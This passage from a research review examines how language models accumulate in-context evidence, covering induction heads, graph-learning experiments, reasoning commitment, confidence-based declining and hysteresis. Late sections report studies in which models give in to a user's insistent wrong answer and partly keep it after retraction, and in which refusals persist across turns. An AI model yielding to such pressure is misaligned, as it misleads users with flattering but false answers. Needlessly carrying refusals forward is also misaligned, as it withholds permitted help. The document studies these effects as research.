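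They also trained a version with no attention in its top two layers. Its error was 0.0016 bits over 20 steps but 1.79 bits over 50, so a network can fit its training length well without learning a method that works on longer sequences. Their measurements suggest that attention mostly brings the relevant information together and that the feed-forward layers do most of the numerical updating. A network with an averaging head can therefore still compute the right answer.

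The results look very different from those of Mohammadpour and Franke, but so do the tasks.

| | Parent and children | Secret code | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Mohammadpour and Franke | Agarwal and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Evidence for one prediction | Up to 2 clues | Up to 18 pairs | 20 steps in training, 50 in testing |
| What the network must track | Direction and number of clues | Which symbols are already taken | Probabilities of five states |
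| Accuracy | Log-odds too low in the untrained case | Within 0.003 bits | Within 0.0001 bits at 20 steps, 0.03 at 50 |

The secret code does not require a running total of evidence. One sighting of a partner rules it out and further sightings add nothing, so an average that shows which symbols are present is enough. The hidden-state task involves evidence of varying strength, but the state keeps changing, so old observations soon stop mattering and the log-odds do not have to build up over 50 steps. Neither study tested a case like a many-shot prompt, which has one fixed hypothesis and perhaps hundreds of weak pieces of evidence for it.

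An explicit running state does not guarantee success either. Agarwal and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory, much like an accumulator. The LSTMs solved the secret code but failed the hidden-state task, with an error of 0.41 bits. Mamba, a newer design that also carries a running state, had an error of 0.024 bits, half that of a comparable transformer.

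An accumulator in a transformer may store probabilities instead of a sum of log-odds. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) proves that a network can make nearly Bayesian predictions if its residual stream contains one vector per task, each scaled by the probability of that task given the prompt. The theorem takes the correct probabilities as given, so it does not explain how the network obtains them from the examples.

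### Induction heads

If a text contains "apple bird" and "apple" appears again later, many transformers raise the probability of "bird". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied the circuit responsible. A *previous-token head* labels each token with the one before it, so "bird" is labeled "apple". At the next "apple", an *induction head* finds the tokens with that label and raises their probability as the next token.

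An induction head also averages. If "bird" followed "apple" three times and "house" did so once, the head favours "bird" by three to one, and it would do the same after 30 and ten occurrences. But D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, show that the start marker changes this. The attention it receives acts like a fixed number of imaginary observations, spread evenly over all possible next tokens. Suppose there are only two possible next words and the marker counts as eight observations, four of each. After n sightings of "apple bird", the probability of "bird" is

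(4 + n)/(8 + n)

which is 60% after two sightings, 78% after ten and 96% after 100.

The head now responds to the amount of evidence, but slowly. The log-odds of "bird" are ln((4+n)/4), or 0.41, 1.25 and 3.26 in the same three cases. They grow as the logarithm of n, and the surprise of "bird" eventually falls as 4/n, a power law with a slope of 1. This is the correct response if the probability that "bird" follows "apple" has to be estimated, as with a coin of unknown bias. It would be much too slow for Wald's problem, which has two fixed hypotheses.

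D'Angelo and colleagues found that trained networks with a start marker matched the best possible predictor when each context had its own unknown probabilities. They also showed that induction heads can give some weight to similar contexts. For example, a head that compares the last two words can still use an earlier passage that matches only one of them, but gives it less weight. Without a start marker, trained networks relied on these partial matches.

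The toy model in which Anil and colleagues derived a power law from averaging is a generalisation of the induction circuit, with whole examples in place of single words. Simplify the average to a single number, h, which approaches v as the prompt grows, and let f(h) be the probability of the new behaviour. For random examples, h differs from v by an error with a mean of zero and a variance of σ²/n. Expanding f around v and averaging over the error gives

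expected probability ≈ f(v) + f″(v)·σ²/(2n)

where f″ is the second derivative. The first-order term disappears because positive and negative errors cancel, which leaves a gap that shrinks as 1/n.

In this model, extra examples only make the average more accurate and dilute the start marker. They can't push the probability of a behaviour past f(v), so if f(v) is below 50%, the probability would stay below 50% even in long prompts. The model also gives a slope of 1 for every task and network size. Anil and colleagues measured steeper slopes in larger networks, so the toy model is at best part of the explanation. They left testing it to future work.

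It is also uncertain how much in-context learning depends on induction heads. These heads appear during training at about the same time as prediction error drops sharply, and researchers widely cite this timing as evidence that the heads underlie in-context learning in general. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, question that conclusion. Adopting a persona, for instance, involves answering statements that have not appeared before, so literal copying can't supply the answers.

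### The dispute over learning a graph

The same question arises for a large model in the experiments with random walks among words. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", on a 4×4 grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the sequence of words visited by a random walk that always moved to a neighbouring square. As the sequence grew, the total probability the model assigned to valid next words rose slowly at first and then quickly.

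The team also averaged the model's internal activity for each word and plotted the 16 averages in the two dimensions along which they varied most. With enough text, the points formed a recognisable grid. To measure how closely the averages matched the grid, the team used *Dirichlet energy*, the sum of the squared distances between the averages for words that are neighbours on the grid. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise rapidly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first works out the structure of the grid and then uses it to predict.

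They also considered whether the model was only memorising. Its accuracy did not follow the curve expected of a model that answers perfectly about a word after seeing it once or twice. But an induction head with a start marker would not follow that curve either, because its confidence grows gradually over many sightings.

In another experiment, they arranged the days of the week around a ring in a scrambled order. Even after a long prompt, the usual order dominated the model's internal activity, and the scrambled order appeared only in weaker directions. The model still learned to predict the new neighbours well, so context can override a trained association without erasing it.

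Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that the model needs no map of the grid. Any word that followed "apple" earlier in the walk must be its neighbour, so copying it always gives a valid answer. Using the same model, Arditi switched off the heads that make up these circuits. Accuracy after a long walk fell from about 90% to about 40% without the 32 strongest induction heads, and to about 30% without the 32 strongest previous-token heads. Switching off 32 other heads at random only reduced it to about 85%.

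Removing the induction heads left the grid-like picture intact, but removing the previous-token heads did not. Arditi suggests that the grid is a by-product of how previous-token heads label each word with the one before it. The word before "apple" is always one of its neighbours, so over a long walk the average vector for "apple" comes to contain a mixture of all its neighbours. When Arditi took 16 random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours, a clear grid appeared. Arditi acknowledges that this does not explain why the grid emerges so late in a real model, since previous-token heads work from the beginning of the text.

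Ransome (2026) found in a replication, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, that the geometry does affect the predictions. Removing the three dimensions that best captured the grid lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. Removing the grid dimensions and switching off heads together lowered accuracy more than switching off heads alone. The geometry is therefore not a mere by-product, but the removed dimensions may contain the labels that induction heads need to find earlier matches. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how the copying heads contribute.

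Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model both infers structure and copies, based partly on curves fitted to prompts that alternate between walks on a grid and walks on a ring. The grid's crossover point came later as the share of ring text increased, which they attribute to competition between two hypotheses. But a copying circuit would show a delay too, because if half of the text comes from the ring, the prompt has to be twice as long to contain the same amount of grid text. Copying could also explain why the model learned the ring sooner. A random walk on a ring returns to the word it just left half of the time, compared with a third of the time on the grid, so a copying circuit would have more recent repetitions to copy. In one fit, the baseline for the starting point also hit the lowest value the researchers allowed, −15, so its estimate is unreliable.

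They also report that a two-dimensional plot of the model's activity shows the ring more clearly after 1,400 words than after 200. Their numerical measure, the Dirichlet energy divided by the overall spread of the vectors, does not support this. They define a lower value as better alignment with the graph, but the value rises from 0.785 with a short prompt to 0.828 with 1,400 words. The later figure has a margin of ±0.076, so the increase may be noise, but the value does not show the fall that their account predicts. On a ring of 16 words, random vectors would score about 1.07 and a perfect circle 0.08, so both values are much closer to no structure than to a ring. The plot may still be right, because it shows only two of the model's 4,096 dimensions and the energy includes them all. But the measured values are inconsistent with the claim that the geometry and the behaviour "move together".

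Kowalyshyn and colleagues mixed the grid and the ring in equal parts, using the same 16 words for both, and the two structures appeared in separate dimensions. They argue that a copying circuit would have blended them. Adding the neighbours from both graphs to random vectors, as Arditi did for one graph, would test this argument directly, but they do not report trying it.

The remaining evidence comes from changing the model's activity. In *activation patching*, a researcher records the activity at one point in the network while it processes one prompt, then inserts that activity while the network processes another. The two prompts here were a grid walk and a ring walk that ended on the same word. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model fully adopts the grid's predictions, the effect was 0.598 after layer 16, 0.860 after layer 26 and 0.987 after layer 30. The last figure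 is weaker evidence than it looks because Llama-3.1-8B has only 32 layers, so by layer 30 the inserted activity already contains nearly the whole prediction, however the network arrived at it.

Patching in late layers also made the model favour grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the final word in the ring prompt. The researchers consider this evidence against copying, but the inserted activity came from a 1,400-word grid walk, in which each possible step would occur about 29 times on average. The induction heads could have copied those neighbours before the researchers recorded the activity.

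Steering gives better evidence of a general signal than patching does, because the steering vector averages activity over many walks instead of copying it from one. The vector is the average activity on grid walks minus the average on ring walks. Adding it to the model's activity on new ring walks at a strength of 5 moved the predictions 45% of the way towards the grid's, while random vectors of the same length and vectors computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. The shift was nearly proportional to the strength, at 9% for a strength of 1 and 18% for 2. But steering did little to make the model favour specific neighbours that were missing from the prompt, which is where a map of the whole grid should have helped most. Both the patching and the steering used prompts of a single length, so they do not show whether the signal grows as evidence accumulates.

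## Do models commit once the evidence passes a bound?

Written reasoning is the best place to look for a stopping bound, because a model usually controls how long it reasons before answering. In the letter-counting games, where evidence arrived piece by piece, models that could answer early mostly waited for the last letter, so their behavior showed no sign of a bound. In written reasoning, no new observations arrive, so the "evidence" is whatever the model works out from a prompt it has already read.

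### Commitment defined in hindsight

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked the answers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, one token at a time. In the main task, the model had to say whether the sum of four numbers is even. It filled in a template of five lines: two partial sums, the total, "even" or "odd", and a verdict of "yes" or "no". At every token before the verdict, the researchers calculated the log-odds of "yes" against "no" from the model's probabilities for the two verdicts.

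They define commitment as the first token at which the log-odds favour the model's eventual answer by at least 2 (a probability of 88%) and after which the model never changes sides before the verdict. On average, the model committed 17 tokens before its verdict, which came after 43 tokens. In another task, where the model judged whether one sum was larger than another, it committed 31 tokens before a verdict at about token 37. Eight of the ten wrong answers in this comparison task also met the definition of commitment.

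In a replication with stricter formatting, the gap in the main task shrank to 3.5 tokens, roughly the distance from the word "even" or "odd" to the verdict. The model may therefore have committed only once it had written that word, which already gave the answer.

This definition depends on what happens later, so nobody can apply it while the model is still writing. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried a simple online rule: stop at the first token where the log-odds are at least 2 away from zero and the most recent readings (up to three) agree. The answer favoured at that point matched the final one only 51% to 52% of the time in three versions of the even-or-odd task, which is about chance, but 95% of the time in the comparison task.

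The rule almost always fired within the first token or two, before the model had added any numbers. The difference between tasks is probably because it is often possible to estimate which of two sums is larger without adding, but rarely possible to tell whether a total is even. The model's preference also switched less often in the comparison task, 1.6 times per answer compared with 2.4 to 6.6 in the others. If log-odds of 2 were a stopping bound, the first crossing would have settled the answer in every task.

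Rules tuned on part of the replication data predicted 90% to 100% of the remaining answers. But they applied only after the model had completed a set share of the template, so they used position as well as log-odds. The template also fixed how much the model wrote, so the experiment can't show what makes a model stop.

### Preferences that keep changing

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which set the length of its own reasoning. The model had to cross a small grid, collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At up to 80 points in the reasoning for each move, the researchers cut the text off, forced a choice among the four directions and read the probabilities. They define commitment as the point after which the preferred direction never changes.

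Over 1,276 decisions, the preferred direction changed 6.0 times on average before commitment. The median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning, with a median of 524 tokens remaining. In 753 decisions, the model wrote that it had settled on a choice. The forced choice had settled earlier in all but one of these, typically by 523 tokens.

Any finite series of preferences has a last change, so a definition of this kind finds a commitment point whether or not a bound exists. These figures therefore do not establish that the model reaches a bound halfway through and that the rest of its writing serves no purpose. A running total that moves up or down at random, with normally distributed steps, no drift and no bounds, changes sign about five times over 77 readings, the average number per decision in this study. In about half of all runs, the last change comes before the halfway point.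 Changes also become rarer with time, as they did in gpt-oss-20b, because the total tends to move away from zero. The grid offers four directions instead of two, and the model's reasoning is surely not a random walk, but a process with no bound can produce nearly the same number of changes and the same median commitment point.

A better test for a bound is whether confident preferences stay fixed. In 8.9% of cases, gpt-oss-20b's preference changed at least once more when the eventual choice already had a probability above 90%.

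Okcu and colleagues also inserted a sentence into the reasoning, stating that the second-most-probable direction was the correct one.

| Probability of the eventual choice | Cases in which the preference switched to the inserted direction |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70% to 85% | 92.5% |
| 85% to 95% | 90.0% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases. The pattern is consistent with a graded belief, since the same evidence overturns a weak preference more easily than a strong one. Kiani, Hanks and Shadlen found the opposite: late pulses of motion had no measurable effect on their monkey's choices. However, the inserted sentence was much stronger evidence than a faint pulse, because it stated the answer outright in words the model might have written itself. Measuring how far a weaker hint moves the log-odds would be a better test.

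### What ends the reasoning?

*Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) reports that models often keep reasoning after they become confident, even though the expected gain from further reasoning is small by then. If reaching a confidence bound ended their reasoning, they would stop soon after becoming confident.

The context around a problem also affects when models stop reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), reasoning in long prompts was 12% shorter than in ordinary prompts before the first candidate answer and 36% shorter after it. When the problem was part of a conversation with several turns, the reductions were 6% and 21%. One could describe this as a lowered bound, but that explains nothing unless the bound can be measured independently.

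Developers can also impose bounds from outside the model. In *Conformal Thinking* (2026), software monitors the model's confidence and ends the reasoning when confidence crosses an upper threshold. A lower threshold ends attempts in which confidence fluctuates without rising, as tends to happen with unsolvable problems. This differs from Wald's lower bound, where crossing means accepting the rival hypothesis.

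Fitting a drift-diffusion model to the length of reasoning would test more directly for an internal bound. The closest existing work appears to be the *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025), which evaluates language models by combining their accuracy on maths problems with the number of tokens they write before answering. It treats length as a second measure of performance, not as the time that accumulating evidence takes to reach a bound.

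Psychologists test the drift-diffusion model by checking that its parameters respond separately. Harder problems should lower only the drift, and an instruction to be careful should widen only the bounds. A language model would have to pass the same test. In the grid experiment, half of the decisions took fewer than 1,480 tokens, but the longest took 9,733. The drift-diffusion model predicts a long tail of this kind, but so do many other processes, so the lengths alone would be weak evidence for it.

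### Confidence and declining to answer

Models can also apply a threshold to their confidence when deciding whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They calculated its confidence from the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to decline. GPT-4o declined 57% of them and was equally likely to answer or decline when its earlier confidence was about 77%.

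Next, they told the model to answer only if its confidence exceeded a stated threshold, and otherwise to ask a better-informed model for help. They varied the threshold from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. Higher thresholds made GPT-4o decline more often, so the instruction did change its behaviour. But the model did not apply the stated threshold exactly. Leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, the fitted threshold at which it declined half the time was

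1.80 × confidence − 97.6

in percentage points. With 80% confidence, it declined half the time when the stated threshold was only 46%, although it should always have answered.

The boundary was also gradual. Its fitted width was 31 points, which implies that raising the share of questions declined from 10% to 90% at a given confidence would take a 136-point change in the threshold, more than the whole scale. Some of this gradualness may come from how confidence was measured. GPT-4o always gave its most probable response, so its choice on each question was fixed, but a sharp rule would still look gradual if the researchers' measure of confidence differed somewhat from the quantity the model used.

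Steering Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, provided causal evidence that confidence affects whether the model declines a question. Pushing its internal activity towards high confidence reduced the share of declined questions to 7%, and pushing it towards low confidence raised the share to 67%. About two thirds of this effect came from changes in confidence, and most of the rest came from changes in the rule that turned confidence into a choice. The effect of the threshold instruction depended on its wording. With the wording used for GPT-4o, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 other wordings and used the most effective one.

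These thresholds apply to confidence that the model has already formed. GPT-4o answered with a single token, so no evidence arrived between the question and the answer. Declining to answer resembles the decision in Wald's test to take another observation, except that no further observation followed. The experiment therefore can't show whether the confidence built up gradually, or whether the model would have ignored further evidence once its confidence passed some level.

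### Wald's test outside the model

Wald's procedure has been useful for deciding how many times to ask a model the same question. A common way to improve accuracy on hard problems is to collect 40 answers and choose the most frequent. In *CONSOL*, Lee, Qi and colleagues (2025) stop collecting answers once a sequential test identifies a winner. The test's null hypothesis is that the two most frequent answers are equally common, and the alternative is that the leading answer is more common.

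In their illustration, the alternative hypothesis is that the leader gets 60% of the answers that go to either it or the runner-up. Each answer for the leader multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.2, and each answer for the runner-up multiplies it by 0.8. With error rates of 5% and 10%, the test declares a winner when the ratio reaches 18, which takes 16 answers if they all go to the leader.

To save more, Lee and colleagues lowered the alternative to 50.01% and raised the second error rate to about 95%. The upper bound is only 1.00048, which the leading answer crosses as soon as it is three answers ahead. The lower bound is practically out of reach, because the leading answer is ahead by definition. Even with two equally common answers, the test would almost always end with a winner, so the nominal 5% error rate no longer holds.

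The shortcut used 64% to 89% fewer tokens than collecting 40 answers. Accuracy stayed within two percentage points on four of the five tests and rose from 70% to 80% on the fifth, a set of competition maths problems.

Wald's test suits repeated answers better than examples in a prompt because each answer is an independent draw from the same distribution. But a counter in the software accumulates the evidence. The model generates each answer from scratch, without the tally in its input, so we can't infer anything from the method's success about how evidence accumulates within a single run.

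### Does the behaviour change back?

Contrary examples might restore the old behaviour completely, partly or not at all. A system shows *hysteresis* if its state depends on its history, as when a piece of iron stays magnetised after the magnet is removed. A stopping bound would produce an extreme form of hysteresis.

In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this with small transformers trained to predict the values of linear and quadratic functions. They showed each network up to 20 examples of one kind of function, then up to 20 of the other, and tested it on the second. More early examples generally increased the error. More later examples reduced it, though each helped less than the one before. The same pattern appeared when they swapped the two kinds of function.

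If the networks had stopped accumulating evidence at a bound, later examples would have had no effect once the early run was long enough. Networks trained on linear and quadratic functions in random alternation came closest to this. After many linear examples, additional quadratic ones helped only slightly. This could also be because the networks never saw a sequence that switched functions during training, so they had no practice in discarding old examples. The networks also had no trained disposition to overcome, and the researchers did not test hysteresis directly by showing the same examples in both orders before the same question.

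*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested pressure from a user instead of from worked examples. The user argued for a wrong answer with growing insistence, then asked the model to ignore the argument. The study covered seven open models on two sets of 500 questions, which gave 14 combinations of model and question set. In one combination, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the wrong answer an average probability of 9% at first, 93% under pressure and 73% after the request to ignore the argument. In another, the larger Qwen2.5-7B went from 10% to 93% and back to 11%. In log-odds, the pressure added about 4.8 in both cases, while the request removed about 1.5 for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger. These log-odds figures are rough because they are calculated from average probabilities.

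An explicit admission by the user that the claim was wrong restored the original behaviour in only 2 of the 14 combinations. Deleting the pressure from the conversation restored it in all 14. In five strongly affected combinations, the excess probability of the wrong answer fell in stages as the researchers deleted more of the pressure:

| Pressure left in the conversation | Excess probability of the wrong answer |
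|---|---|
| All of it | 46 points |
| All but the strongest turn | 41 points |
| Only the weakest turns | 28 points |
| None | 0 points |

Shnaidman calls the remaining effect "sycophancy hysteresis", but a plain sum of evidence would produce the same effect if the retraction were weaker evidence than the pressure before it. New evidence could still reverse the models' answers, which is the strongest sign that they had not locked them in. When Shnaidman added trusted information about the correct answer and left the pressure in place, the share of wrong answers that followed the user fell from 41% to 4%. This information was unusually strong evidence because it came from the benchmark's answer key. The conversation also contained the model's own earlier wrong answers, and the experiment cannot separate their influence from the user's.

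Refusal may be especially persistent. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) measured how strongly behaviour in one turn carried over to later turns, and found the largest effect for refusals and the smallest for invented facts. But the carryover disappeared in inconsistent conversations, and a decision that had passed a stopping bound should have survived them.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies uses worked examples to move a trained disposition past its crossover point and then back again. A researcher could do this with one of Bigelow and colleagues' personas by extending the earlier test for a bound, which places a contrary example after runs of supporting examples of different lengths. The researcher would keep adding contrary examples until the log-odds returned to zero.

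The table shows how many contrary examples this would take in three cases, all starting from log-odds of −6. Each example adds 0.5 to the log-odds in the case with equal weights and the case with a bound. In the case with fading, each example adds 1 when new and loses 10% of its remaining weight with every later example.

| Supporting examples | Contrary examples needed: equal weights | Older examples fade | Stopping bound at +6 |
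|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 50 | 38 | 3 | No number is enough |
| 200 | 188 | 3 | No number is enough |

Showing the same examples in the opposite order would test for hysteresis, and unrelated text of the same length would control for the effect of distance. Unequal weighting of positions could still look like hysteresis, so the researcher would also need to measure each position's weight.

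In a second version, the model could either answer or request another example after each one. If it stopped at a bound, the log-odds at stopping should be about the same after 10 examples as after 100, just as neurons in LIP fire at about the same rate just before quick and slow decisions. If it instead tended to stop after a similar number of examples regardless of their strength, the log-odds at stopping would vary with the strength of the evidence.
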